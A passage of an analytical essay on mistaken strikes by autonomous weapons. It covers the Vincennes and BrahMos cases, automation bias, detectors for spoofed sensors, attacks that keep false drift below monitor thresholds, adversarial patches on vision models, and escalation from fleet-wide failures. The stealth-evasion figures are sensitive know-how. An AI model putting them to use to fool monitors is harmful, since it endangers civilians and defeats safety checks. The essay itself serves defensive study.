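The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system had collected accurate data, unlike the sensors in the Soviet false alarm. An operator had picked up a military identification signal once and linked it to the airliner. The operator had to move the equipment's search area by hand, and it may still have covered the airfield at Bandar Abbas, so the signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground there. After the operator linked the signal to the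 airliner, the air-defence team was convinced that it was tracking an F-14 fighter.

In the last minute or so, a crew member repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. His own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the report on without looking at his own display, which also showed the altitude. "I had no reason to doubt them," he said of the men who had informed him. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that couldn't show altitude in real time. According to the general who reviewed the inquiry, the captain had less than a minute to decide.

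The inquiry's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress reject information that conflicts with what they expect. Cox (2018), who directs the US Navy's history office, gives another explanation in *The Fog of War*. Cox writes that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to an American jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the answer he got correctly described the jet, which was descending, and not the airliner. The two explanations are compatible. The change of number could have started or reinforced the error, but it doesn't explain why the adviser never checked his display.

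Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. The general thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have settled the decision, given the other uncertainties and the lack of time. Crowe also put the main responsibility on Iran. The American military was judging its own crew, and Cox notes that the public version of the inquiry initially left out that the cruiser had entered Iranian waters.

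The crew of the Vincennes had accurate information, and a human decided to fire, but the crew failed to check their beliefs against that information. An abort command would have been useless, because nobody on the cruiser knew there was a reason to use it.

### Trust in automation

Writers often cite Vincennes as a case of automation bias, which means relying too much on a machine's output. Kania writes that Aegis misidentified the airliner and that the crew trusted it too much to object. This conflicts with the inquiry, which noted that Aegis could not identify aircraft types. The crew misidentified the airliner themselves and then ignored what the machine showed.

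The commander of another ship, the frigate USS Sides, had concluded from his own radar that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, he assumed that the more advanced automated system on Vincennes gave its crew a better picture, so he didn't pass on his assessment, and Vincennes lost an independent check.

After the Patriot shootings of 2003, Army researchers blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", as Scharre reports. Such trust can develop for understandable reasons. If software is right 99 times in 100, an operator who checks every choice will almost always find that the check was unnecessary. Suppose that an attentive operator would catch 90 per cent of the remaining errors, but now approves 80 per cent of the software's choices without really checking them. The share of wrong attacks that still go ahead is

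1% × (1 − 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82 per cent

An operator who checked every choice would reduce the error rate to 0.1 per cent. The weapon in this example officially has a human in the loop, but that person stops fewer than one error in five.

Sharkey claims that people who don't take at least a minute to think will overlook contradictory information, suppress doubt and conform to expectations. He cites a century of psychological research in general terms, and an exact threshold of one minute seems doubtful, but the description fits what happened on the Vincennes well. More automation doesn't necessarily make supervision easier. UNIDIR cites aerospace research in which automation sometimes increased the operator's workload and made it harder to understand what the system was doing.

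Operators can also intervene when they shouldn't. In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. The pilots recognised the sensor failure within 11 seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then made a series of errors that stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. Besides being told to distrust their equipment, operators therefore need practice in recognising when it has failed and enough information to know what to do next.

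An operator who can't prevent a weapon's first mistaken strike may still prevent the next one. Scharre points out that Patriot crews regained control after each mistaken shooting, whereas a fully autonomous version might have continued to fire at friendly aircraft. This is probably the strongest argument for human supervision, because operators only have to notice that something terrible has happened and have a way to stop the weapon.

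### The BrahMos launch

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew into Pakistan and crashed near the city of Mian Channu. According to the Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, Pakistani officials said the missile was unarmed, but a military spokesman said its path had endangered passenger flights. The BrahMos can carry a nuclear warhead. The accident shows people failing to stop a dangerous launch and then having little time to correct it, although the BrahMos isn't an autonomous weapon and the published accounts don't blame a deceived sensor.

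India first blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. An inquiry later found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them, according to TRT World's *India sacks officers for accidental firing of missile into Pakistan*. The air force told a court that the crew knew the missile's combat connectors were still attached to a junction box but failed to stop the launcher's commander from firing, according to The Week's *Firing of Brahmos missile to Pakistan* (2024).

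One of the dismissed officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, disputes his share of the blame. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani research institute, quotes Sharma's court petition as saying that other officers overrode safety messages on a screen and ignored a bright red warning about firing a live weapon. Sharma has an interest in blaming others, and a Pakistani institute has an interest in making India look careless. If the claim is true, the officers dismissed a correct warning from the equipment. Either way, the several trained people at the launcher didn't prevent the launch.

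Pakistan's air force tracked the missile for about seven minutes but had no way to make it self-destruct. According to Dawn's *Why did India fail to immediately inform about accidental missile launch*, Pakistan asked India whether the missile had a self-destruct mechanism and, if so, why it hadn't worked. The inquiry's finding, as TRT World quotes it, explains only the launch. If the missile had such a mechanism, someone in India had a few minutes at most to realise what had happened, work out where the missile was going and send the command.

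Pakistan also asked why India hadn't told it about the launch immediately and demanded a joint investigation, according to Cyprus Mail's *Pakistan demands joint probe into accidental India missile fire* (2022). With a prompt call, India could have told the people watching the missile on radar that the launch was an accident, though it couldn't have brought the missile back. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation* reports that an Indian government lawyer later told the Delhi High Court that the launch could have led to war.

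## Detecting a deceived sensor on board

When a weapon is out of contact with mission control, only its own software can detect a false reading in time. The software can compare the reading with another sensor's reading, a stored map, or a prediction based on how the weapon was moving a moment ago. If the difference is larger than normal errors would explain, something is wrong, although the comparison may not show which of the two is false.

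### The residual test

Engineers compared sensor readings with predictions to find broken sensors long before spoofing became a concern. The software predicts what a sensor should report next. For example, a drone flying east at 50 metres a second should be 50 metres further east one second later, adjusted for any acceleration it measured. The software subtracts this prediction from the actual reading, and the difference is called the residual.

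The software then divides the residual by σ, the typical size of the difference when nothing is wrong. A residual of 12 metres means little if the normal difference is 10 metres, and a lot if it is 2. Squaring the result removes the sign, and the software raises an alarm if the square exceeds a threshold α:

z = ((reading − prediction) / σ)²

alarm if z > α

With a residual of 12 metres and a σ of 4, z is 9.

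If a weapon has m sensors with independent errors, the software can add up their squares:

z = (r₁/σ₁)² + (r₂/σ₂)² + … + (rₘ/σₘ)²

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the general form, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and the matrix Σ holds their expected sizes and any correlations between them. If the errors follow a bell curve and there is no attack, z has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom. Its average is then m, and the designer can look up how often it will exceed any threshold by chance.

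For three sensors with only normal errors, z exceeds 11.3 in 1 per cent of checks, so an alarm set at 11.3 has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If each sensor is off by twice its normal error, z is 2² + 2² + 2² = 12 and the alarm goes off. Each sensor would have passed a separate test with the same false-alarm rate, because a single sensor has to be off by about 2.6 times its normal error to fail.

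### Missed attacks and false alarms

A low threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. With one sensor, one check a second and α = 9, chance alone sets off the alarm in 0.27 per cent of checks, or about once every six minutes. A weapon that aborted that often would be useless. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) describes how to calculate the threshold from an acceptable false-alarm rate. Raising α to 25 reduces false alarms to about one every 20 days of flight, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a false shift of 3σ at each check from 50 per cent to 2 per cent.

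A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, improves on this by keeping a running total:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

At each check the software adds the new z to a running total, subtracts a fixed allowance b, and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. With one sensor and no attack, z averages 1, so if b is 1.5 the total keeps falling back to zero. A steady false shift of 1σ raises the average to 2, and the total climbs by about 0.5 per check. If the threshold is 50, the alarm sounds after about 100 seconds. The simple test with α = 25 would take nearly nine hours on average to catch the same shift, and in this example it would also raise more false alarms.

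Murguia and Ruths also calculate how much harm an attacker can do without setting off an alarm. In the one-sensor example, an attacker who knew the settings exactly could hold a reading 5σ away from the prediction under the simple test, but only about 1.2σ away in the long run under CUSUM. *Filtering Approaches for Dealing with Noise in Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes a "hidden" attack, which sets off alarms only as often as ordinary noise does, so the number of alarms doesn't reveal the attack.

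### A drift that hides in the sensor's own error

These calculations assume that the prediction stays correct while the reading is false. A weapon predicts its position from accelerometers, whose own errors build up, and a patient spoofer can exploit this. Take the slow false acceleration a = 0.01 m/s² from the earlier spoofing example. After a time t, the satellite position differs from the inertial prediction by ½at². If the accelerometer has a typical constant error of σₐ, the expected error of the prediction is ½σₐt². Dividing one by the other gives

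½at² / ½σₐt² = a / σₐ

The time cancels out because the uncertainty of the prediction grows as fast as the false shift, so waiting longer doesn't help the test. If σₐ is also 0.01 m/s², the ratio is 1 after one minute and still 1 after ten minutes, so z stays at its normal average of 1 even though the false shift has reached 1.8 kilometres.

An inertial unit ten times as accurate raises the ratio to 10 and z to 100. The alarm would go off within about a minute, once the shift stood out from the receiver's ordinary errors of a few metres. To bring z back to 1, the spoofer would have to reduce the false acceleration to 0.001 m/s², which produces a shift of about 180 metres in ten minutes. With α = 9, the ratio can go up to 3 without setting off the alarm, so the spoofer could hide shifts approaching 5.4 kilometres with the original unit and 540 metres with the more accurate one.

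The example assumes motion in one direction, a constant accelerometer error, and a perfectly known starting position and speed. It also leaves out the gyroscopes. A tilt error of only 0.06 degrees makes the software count part of gravity as a sideways acceleration of 0.01 m/s², so a real unit could drift faster than it would from accelerometer error alone. As described earlier, in-flight calibration may also adjust the accelerometers to match the false signal, but the attacker has to control the receiver for the full ten minutes.

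A sensor whose error doesn't grow with time makes this attack much harder. Suppose a camera matches the ground to a map with a typical error of 50 metres, and the software raises an alarm at three times that. The false shift reaches 150 metres after

√(2 × 150 / 0.01) ≈ 173 seconds

The camera would reveal the deception in about three minutes, provided it could see recognisable ground.

Researchers still regard slow drift as a weak point of these tests. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) notes that residual tests detect sudden jumps well but miss a slow drift until it is large enough to affect the estimated position. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) warns that slow spoofing can imitate natural GPS drift and stay below fixed thresholds.

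### How many false sensors can a system tolerate?

Detecting a false reading is easier than finding the correct one. If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the software can't determine which. Adding a third altimeter can make it possible to identify the wrong one if the other two are correct.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) proved in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that if an attacker can make corrupted sensors report anything at all, software can be sure of recovering a system's state only if fewer than half the sensors are corrupted. A system's state is the set of quantities that describe it at one moment, such as position and speed. The software can therefore tolerate at most one corrupted sensor out of three or four, and two out of five.

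Suppose a drone has four sensors, and two give readings that fit a location over a forest while the other two fit a location over a town. Either pair could be false, and no calculation can determine which. In general, a drone can distinguish two possible states only if they would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors, where q is the number the attacker has corrupted.

Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all systems in their mathematical model reach this limit. The exceptions have special structure, and a drone can be one of them. Accelerometers and gyroscopes give the same readings over the forest as over the town if the drone is moving in the same way. If only the satellite receiver measures absolute position, a drone with ten sensors has just one that can distinguish the two places, and the drone can't tolerate losing it. Knowing the launch point helps, because the drone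 can then use its inertial sensors to estimate its position, but the estimate is subject to the drift described above.

The proof also relies on assumptions that a weapon wouldn't fully meet. The system must follow linear equations that the software knows exactly, its measurements must be free of noise, and the attacker must keep attacking the same sensors. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends this line of work to noisy measurements. Finding the smallest set of false sensors that explains the readings can also take impractically long when there are many sensors, so Fawzi and colleagues propose a faster method that works under stricter conditions.

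The theorem counts corrupted sensors without asking how they came to be corrupted. In practice, this makes shared weaknesses very important. Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each of three sensors independently. The chance of losing at least two is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ ≈ 2.8 per cent

If two of the sensors share a weakness, so that one attack always corrupts both, the chance rises to 10 per cent. Two satellite receivers that accept the same counterfeit signal are in effect one sensor, as are two cameras running the same vision model. Sensors of different types can also share a weakness, such as the common wiring that the electromagnetic attack on motion sensors exploited. A designer should therefore count the separate attacks needed to produce a false majority, rather than the sensors on the weapon.

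### Monitors tested on real and simulated drones

A drone's motors and weight limit how it can respond to a command, and a monitor can use this to check its sensors. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, called these patterns of response control invariants. They recorded commands and movements on test flights and fitted linear equations to them. They then added a small program to the control software that used the equations to predict the drone's angles. The program summed the differences between the predicted and measured angles over a short period, so that a single gust would not set off the alarm.

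The team applied the method to 11 drones and ground vehicles. It detected false sensor readings, false motor signals and corrupted settings, added less than 2.3 per cent to the running time, and raised no false alarms in normal operation.

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) replaced the linear equations with the full physics of a quadcopter and the fixed time period with a CUSUM test. In one example, the monitor detected a false GPS signal after 0.2 seconds. In tests with false gyroscope readings, it caught nearly all the attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent. The team's own version of the older method could also catch nearly all of them, but with a false-alarm rate of about 40 per cent. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2018 finding of no false alarms, because Quinonez and colleagues had to set the threshold low enough to catch weak attacks.

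SAVIOR used about 5.4 per cent of the drone's processor time, which even a cheap weapon could probably handle. Wind is a bigger problem. The model assumed still air, so a strong gust set off a false alarm in simulation. Adding a wind sensor to the simulation helped. The team flew its real drone when there was no significant wind, and launched all the attacks from software on the vehicle instead of a transmitter outside it.

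An attacker who knows about such monitors can stay within the margin they leave for wind and noise. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman (2019), in *Out of Control*, tested this on a real drone, a real rover and several simulated vehicles, using monitors like the one from 2018. They report moving a drone more than 100 metres off course on a 5-kilometre mission without an alarm. They could also make a drone crash while landing. Monitors are less accurate when a vehicle changes from one kind of flight to another, so their thresholds have to be looser. The same difficulty might arise when a strike drone goes from level flight into its final dive, when an error matters most. *Stealthy Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles Protected by Control-based Intrusion Detection Techniques* (2020), an expanded version of the study, reaches the same conclusion.

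A weapon that drifts 100 metres off course over 5 kilometres can hit the wrong building. But some of these attacks require malicious code on the vehicle, which is much harder to arrange than a radio signal. Better monitors also reduce how much an attacker can falsify without being detected. Quinonez and colleagues tested an older monitor and SAVIOR by feeding each a false altitude for 20 seconds, adjusted to stay just below its alarm threshold. The simulated drone crashed with the older monitor. With SAVIOR, it changed height slowly and recovered when the attack ended.

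### Newer work on slow drift and swarms

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, look for signs of slow spoofing in the model that a drone uses to navigate. The model is trained by trial and error, and part of it continually estimates how well the flight is likely to go. They apply a statistical test for sudden changes in the pattern of these estimates. They report higher accuracy, fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks than conventional spoofing detectors, but the method applies only to drones that navigate with this kind of model.

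Drones in a swarm can detect an ordinary spoofer by exchanging their computed positions, because the spoofer makes them all compute the same one. A more careful attacker could shift the whole swarm by the same amount, which leaves the distances between the drones correct. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines this attack in simulation. A monitor that checked each drone's own position residuals caught the attack in 1 run in 10 at a drift of half a centimetre a second, and in every run at one centimetre a second. A detector that used trusted outside position references ("anchors") caught it in every run at both rates.

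The drift that the monitor usually missed adds up to only 3 metres in ten minutes, which is a good result if it holds on real hardware. Vibration, wind and cheap sensors could all make the result worse. The monitor can raise an alarm but can't recover the drones' true positions, and a strike drone deep in hostile territory would seldom have an anchor to help it.

Another check relies on a spoofer being much closer than a satellite. When a drone moves to another place in the swarm, its distance from a nearby transmitter changes in a way that its distance from a satellite wouldn't. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) tests for this difference, again in simulation. With range measurements accurate to about a metre, variants of an earlier test left between 1.36 and 5.47 square kilometres where a spoofer could escape detection. The new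 test left a single cell of the map. One form of the test looks for a signal that grows with roughly the fourth power of the swarm's width, so the signal is about 123 times as strong for a swarm 300 metres across as for one 90 metres across. The test would help little or not at all for drones flying close together or alone.

### Defending the vision model

A vision model can't use laws of motion to predict that the next object will be a bus. Designers have tried to make the model itself harder to deceive. In adversarial training, the developer repeatedly searches for the pattern p that causes the worst error and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. The aim is to choose the model's settings w so that

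average over images of [ worst error over p of model w on (image with p) ]

is as small as possible. This helps against the kinds of pattern used in training, and less against others. It also takes a lot of computing time, and it often makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

Other defences alter the image before it reaches the model, by blurring it slightly or finding and covering suspicious areas. These can work well until an attacker designs a pattern to defeat them, so a fair test has to include an attacker who knows how the defence works.

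Masking can guarantee that a small patch didn't cause the model's answer. The software covers part of the image with a grey square and runs the model, then repeats this with the square in other positions until any small patch must have been completely covered at least once. If the model identifies a bus every time, the patch can't have caused that answer, because it was hidden in at least one of the images. If the answers differ, the software can stop the attack. The guarantee applies only to patches smaller than the square. With 36 positions and 30 frames a second, the model would also have to run 1,080 times a second, which is a lot for the small computer on a cheap drone.

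A version of the residual test that checks the target's size in the image can also help. If a drone halves its distance to a vehicle, the vehicle's image should double in height, say from 40 pixels to 80. A bounding box that stays the same size or shrinks, as in the umbrella attack on camera drones, would produce a large residual. A full-size dummy passes this test because it grows in the image as a real launcher would.

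Checking for physical consistency has also helped protect lidar from spoofing. A real car blocks the laser and hides whatever is behind it, while injected points may not. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) presents a recognition method that makes better use of such clues, and reports that it reduced the average success rate of the paper's own spoofing attack to about 2.3 per cent. The attack was on models for self-driving cars, so the figure is weak evidence about the cameras that most strike drones use.

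The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has funded work on these problems. Its GARD programme (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) began in 2019 and looked for defences against broad classes of attack instead of one known pattern. It also produced public tools for testing models, including photographs of printed adversarial patterns. A later programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to test AI-enabled military systems under realistic conditions. This shift to realistic testing is sensible, since a defence that works on photographs may fail on a moving drone. Neither programme has publicly demonstrated a weapon whose vision model withstands a well-informed attacker.

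### What should the weapon do after an alarm?

A detector is useful only if the weapon can respond safely. Quinonez and colleagues left the response to future work, and most of the other experiments also end once the detector raises an alarm.

A drone that cannot rely on its satellite receiver may not be able to find its way back to base, and if it tries, it could bring a live warhead over its own side's troops. Loitering gives the software time to collect more readings, and mission control time to intervene if the link still works. But loitering uses fuel, and a drone circling on inertial navigation gradually drifts.

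Disarming depends least on the sensors. The weapon keeps flying but can't set off its charge or release a munition, so a wrong position matters much less. It may still fall on somebody, and an enemy may recover it intact. Self-destruction prevents recovery and any later attack, but the debris falls wherever the weapon is. That risk is reasonable over open sea but not over a city, and a weapon with a false position may be unable to determine which is below it.

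Continuing can also be reasonable if the remaining sensors are good enough. Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020), in *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, tested a system that replaces false readings with predicted ones. It prevented crashes under various attacks on six vehicles, including a real quadcopter and a rover. Among later studies, *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (2022) addresses how to identify the attacked sensors, and *SpecGuard* (2024) addresses how to keep to the mission's rules during recovery. These methods can keep a drone upright for a short time, but they can't replace a satellite receiver for an hour, because a predicted position drifts just as an inertial one does.

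The response could also be gradual. The survey of drone traffic management calls for research on flight software that changes a drone's degree of autonomy or its mission when it detects possible spoofing. On a weapon, such software might withdraw permission to select new targets when the residual is moderately large, and disarm the weapon when it is very large. The threshold for the first step could then be low, because a false alarm would cause only a delay. *Risks and Control Measures for Assuring the Safety*, a 2025 review by Maathuis and Cools, describes a similar arrangement for cyber-attacks, in which a drone switches to a secure mode when its software detects a breach of security rules.

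The right response depends on the mission as well as the alarm. A weapon searching for warships far from any coast can safely do several things that would be reckless near a town. Mission planners therefore have to choose the response before launch, since they may have no contact with the weapon afterwards.

### Automatic termination and geographic limits

An automatic flight-termination system does the job of the safety officer at a missile test range, but from on board the vehicle. Before launch, engineers load the limits into a separate computer, which tracks the vehicle's position and speed and ends the flight if the predicted landing point crosses a limit. SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket has flown with such a system since 2017.

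The system also needs a rule for missing data. A simple one gives the vehicle only as much time as it would need to reach the limit:

time allowed = distance to the limit / greatest possible speed

A drone that can fly at 50 metres a second and loses its position 30 kilometres from a border has 600 seconds to recover it before it could cross. This time limit works well against jamming, because the computer can detect that the data are missing. Spoofing is harder to handle because the computer receives a complete and plausible position.

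A geographic limit, or geofence, has the same weakness. The weapon stores the boundary of the area in which it may attack, and its software blocks any attack outside that area. If a spoofer shifts the computed position, the software can place a drone well inside the boundary when it is actually over a town outside. The software then permits the strike, even though it is working as designed.

Planners can allow for this by drawing the stored boundary inside the real one, with a margin at least as large as the error an attacker could hide. In the drift example, if the false acceleration equals the accelerometer's own error, 30 minutes without an independent position check would require a margin of 16.2 kilometres with the cheaper inertial unit and 1.6 kilometres with the better one. A 16-kilometre margin would rule out many missions near towns or borders, so an independent position fix, such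 as a map match, is very valuable.

A timer is cruder but much harder to deceive. If the weapon disarms itself 20 minutes after launch and can't fly faster than 50 metres a second over the ground, it can't attack anything more than 60 kilometres away, even if its receiver gives a false position. The timer has to run on an internal clock, because a spoofer can also falsify satellite time. Even with all these limits, a weapon could attack the wrong object inside the permitted area.

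### How an enemy can provoke aborts

In the calculations above, random noise caused the false alarms, and the designer could choose how often they happened. But an enemy can cause as many alarms as it likes with a crude false signal or a burst of interference, which takes less skill than a deception that stays below the threshold. If every alarm ends the mission, the enemy can defend itself effectively against air attack with an inexpensive transmitter.

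Suppose an army launches 100 weapons that abort on any alarm, and the defender's interference sets off the alarm in 90 of them, so only ten continue. A commander who sees this happen several times will want a higher alarm threshold or no automatic abort at all. Either change makes the weapons more likely to get through, but also more likely to continue when someone has deceived their sensors. The defender can therefore weaken the safeguard without attempting a deception, by causing more aborts than the commander will accept.

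The way weapons respond to conflicting sensor readings can make things worse. If they self-destruct, the defender can influence where the debris falls by choosing where to transmit. If they return to base, the defender can send armed drones back towards the people who launched them.

One way to reduce the incentive is to make the response temporary. A drone could disarm when it entered an area of interference, continue on inertial navigation, and rearm only after independent sensors agreed on its position again. At 50 metres a second, it would take 1,000 seconds to fly straight through a circle of interference 50 kilometres across. In that time, an accelerometer error of 0.01 m/s² would put its computed position off by 5 kilometres, and an error a tenth as large would put it off by 500 metres. The drone would need a clear view of recognisable ground to correct its position. If the interference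 continued all the way to the target, the drone would have to stay disarmed, and the defender would have prevented the strike.

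## How one wrong strike could become a catastrophe

A mistaken strike by one weapon may kill several people and have no wider effect. It could become a catastrophe if many weapons make the same mistake at once, if the weapon hits something exceptionally dangerous, or if a government takes the strike for a deliberate attack and retaliates. These dangers can combine, because a hundred simultaneous mistakes look much more like a deliberate attack than a single mistake does.

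### When a whole fleet fails

Suppose an army launches 100 autonomous weapons, and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking a wrong target. The average is one wrong attack per raid. If the failures are independent, the chance of exactly k wrong attacks is

C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k weapons out of 100. Adding this up for every k from 10 to 100 gives about 1 in 13 million. An army that launched such a raid every day would wait some 36,000 years, on average, for ten or more wrong attacks at once.

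Suppose that all 100 weapons share a flaw that makes every one of them attack wrongly in one raid out of 100 and has no effect in the rest. The average is still one wrong attack per raid, but all 100 now come in the same raid. With daily raids, that would happen on average once every three months or slightly longer. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or attack makes many units fail together.

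A shared flaw is also harder to discover in advance. In 20 trial raids, independent failures would produce about 20 wrong attacks, and the army would know it had a problem. With the shared flaw, there is an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) that all 20 trials pass without a wrong attack.

A real fleet would probably have both independent and shared failures. If a shared cause accounts for only a tenth of each weapon's 1 per cent chance of failure, the chance that all 100 fail together is about 1 in 1,000. That is about 13,000 times the chance of ten or more failures if every failure were independent. Making each weapon more reliable does little to reduce this risk unless it also removes the shared cause.

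Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the combined damage that all weapons of one type could do if they began to fail at once. In his example, the onboard computers of eight F-22 fighters shut down when the planes crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The designers knew about the date line, but their tests hadn't revealed how crossing it would affect the software. Scharre also cites estimates that rigorous testing has in some cases reduced errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines still contains 100 to 500 errors, most of them harmless, and every weapon that runs the program has the same errors.

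Differences between people offer some protection against repeated errors. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is true of individual slips, but people with the same training and equipment can share errors. Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust the same software, which misclassified more than one friendly aircraft.

The 1 per cent in these examples refers to failures that happen by chance, but an adversary who discovers a shared flaw can wait until many weapons are in the air before exploiting it. One spoofer can give the same false position to every receiver in range, and one altered map file can reach a whole fleet.

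Launching in waves would limit the damage. If the army sends ten single-use weapons at a time and learns what they hit before sending the next ten, the shared flaw causes at most ten wrong attacks. But waves take longer, give the defender time to prepare, and help only if somebody can see the results. The army could also give half the fleet different software. If each version independently has a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, the chance of 100 wrong attacks falls to 1 in 10,000, but the chance of at least 50 nearly doubles, to about 2 per cent.

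Weapons that fail together may not attack anything. A fault like the one on the F-22s would more likely bring drones down. Scharre mentions another possibility, which he credits to the researcher John Borrie, that weapons could stop responding to commands and keep patrolling. Their own side might then have to avoid the area as if it were a minefield.

### A single hit on something dangerous

Mistaken shootdowns killed 290 people on Iran Air Flight 655 and 176 on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752. On the ground, a single hit could do comparable harm if it released chlorine or ammonia near a city or set off an ammunition depot. A nuclear reactor is better protected by thick concrete, but the plant needs electricity and water to keep its fuel cool, and the equipment that supplies them is easier to damage.

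In February 2025 a drone carrying explosives tore a hole in the steel shelter over the wrecked reactor at Chernobyl. Radiation levels outside stayed normal. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and there is no public evidence that anyone had deceived the drone's sensors.

A drone that falls out of the sky hits such a place only by chance. Suppose a chemical plant covers 0.04 square kilometres, and a lost drone comes down at random somewhere in an area of 2,000. The chance that it lands on the plant is

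0.04 / 2,000 = 1 in 50,000

An autonomous weapon steers toward objects that its software accepts as targets, which can make it much more likely to hit a dangerous object than a weapon that lands at random. If it is looking for fuel tanks and its software accepts 20 objects in the area, including the ammonia tanks at an industrial plant, the chance that it attacks the ammonia tanks could be 1 in 20, which is 2,500 times the chance of hitting them at random. These numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any dangerous object that resembles a military target. Planners can forbid attacks around known plants, but this works only while the weapon's position estimate is correct.

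Some military sites are politically dangerous to hit because they have both nuclear and conventional roles. A radar that watches for nuclear missiles may also support ordinary air defence, and one command network may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Analysts call such targets entangled. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) warns that China, Russia and the United States all appear to plan non-nuclear attacks on entangled targets in a conventional war, and that the country attacked might fear for its nuclear forces. A radar-hunting weapon like the Harpy could attack such a site even if nobody planned it, because its receiver can't detect what else the radar is used for.

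In May 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. This case is reassuring, but Russia had other radars and little reason to expect a nuclear attack at the time.

### When a mistake looks like an attack

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) distinguishes two ways a state can escalate a conflict without meaning to. In accidental escalation, a malfunction, human error or loss of control causes an act that the state did not intend. In inadvertent escalation, the state acts on purpose but doesn't realise that it is crossing an adversary's limit. A deceived weapon could lead to both if it strikes by accident and the victim then deliberately retaliates without realising that its reply crosses the other state's limit.

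The victim has to judge whether the strike was deliberate from what the weapon hit and what else was happening. Suppose a deliberate strike has an 80 per cent chance of hitting something valuable, and a stray weapon has a 5 per cent chance. When something valuable is hit, the odds that the strike was deliberate rise by a factor of 80 / 5 = 16. In calm times, officials might start from odds of 1 to 99, and

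1 to 99 becomes 16 to 99, or 14 per cent

In a crisis they might start from 1 to 4, and

1 to 4 becomes 16 to 4, or 80 per cent

The same damage therefore looks like a probable accident in one case and a probable attack in the other.

An autonomous weapon makes this judgement harder because it looks for valuable things to hit even when it is in the wrong place. If a stray autonomous weapon hits something valuable half the time, the factor is only 80 / 50 = 1.6, and the probability that the strike in the crisis was deliberate falls from 80 to 29 per cent. But officials will allow for this only if they know what kind of weapon it was. A fleet-wide failure would mislead them further if they assumed that weapons fail independently, because they would put the chance of ten or more failures at 1 in 13 million and conclude that somebody had ordered the attack.

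Officials may also have too little time to find out. Estonian prosecutors spent seven months investigating one drone without establishing where it came from. In the 2020 commentary *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation*, Burgess Laird of RAND, an American research institute, argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed will fear a sudden, crippling strike. It may then feel pressure to strike first. Laird adds that machines could misread signals between governments. If one side reduced its attacks to make room for talks, the other side's weapons might advance if they were programmed to exploit every opportunity.

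Laird also imagines a war in the Baltic around 2030, in which NATO swarms attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO would regard this as part of a conventional campaign, but Moscow might fear the start of an attempt to disable its nuclear forces. The swarms in this scenario work as intended, and Laird attributes the danger to speed and to conventional targets that are entangled with nuclear forces. A deceived weapon would add to that danger by hitting such a target when nobody had decided to.

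A third party that wants two rivals to fight might hack one state's weapon and use it to attack the other, which Horowitz and his co-authors call catalytic escalation. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, also considers it conceivable that other states or even non-state groups could cause escalation between the United States and Russia, particularly through cyber-attacks. An outsider might be able to provoke such a conflict by deceiving a weapon's sensors, without access to its software. The outsider would still have to get close to the weapon's route, know roughly where it was going and avoid discovery. Researchers have traced interference in the Baltic to within a kilometre of particular Russian sites, so an outsider using a transmitter could be identified.

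The possibility of deception also gives governments an excuse. A state could attack on purpose and then claim that somebody had spoofed its weapon. If rivals expect such claims, they are less likely to believe a government whose weapon really did go astray.

### RAND's wargame

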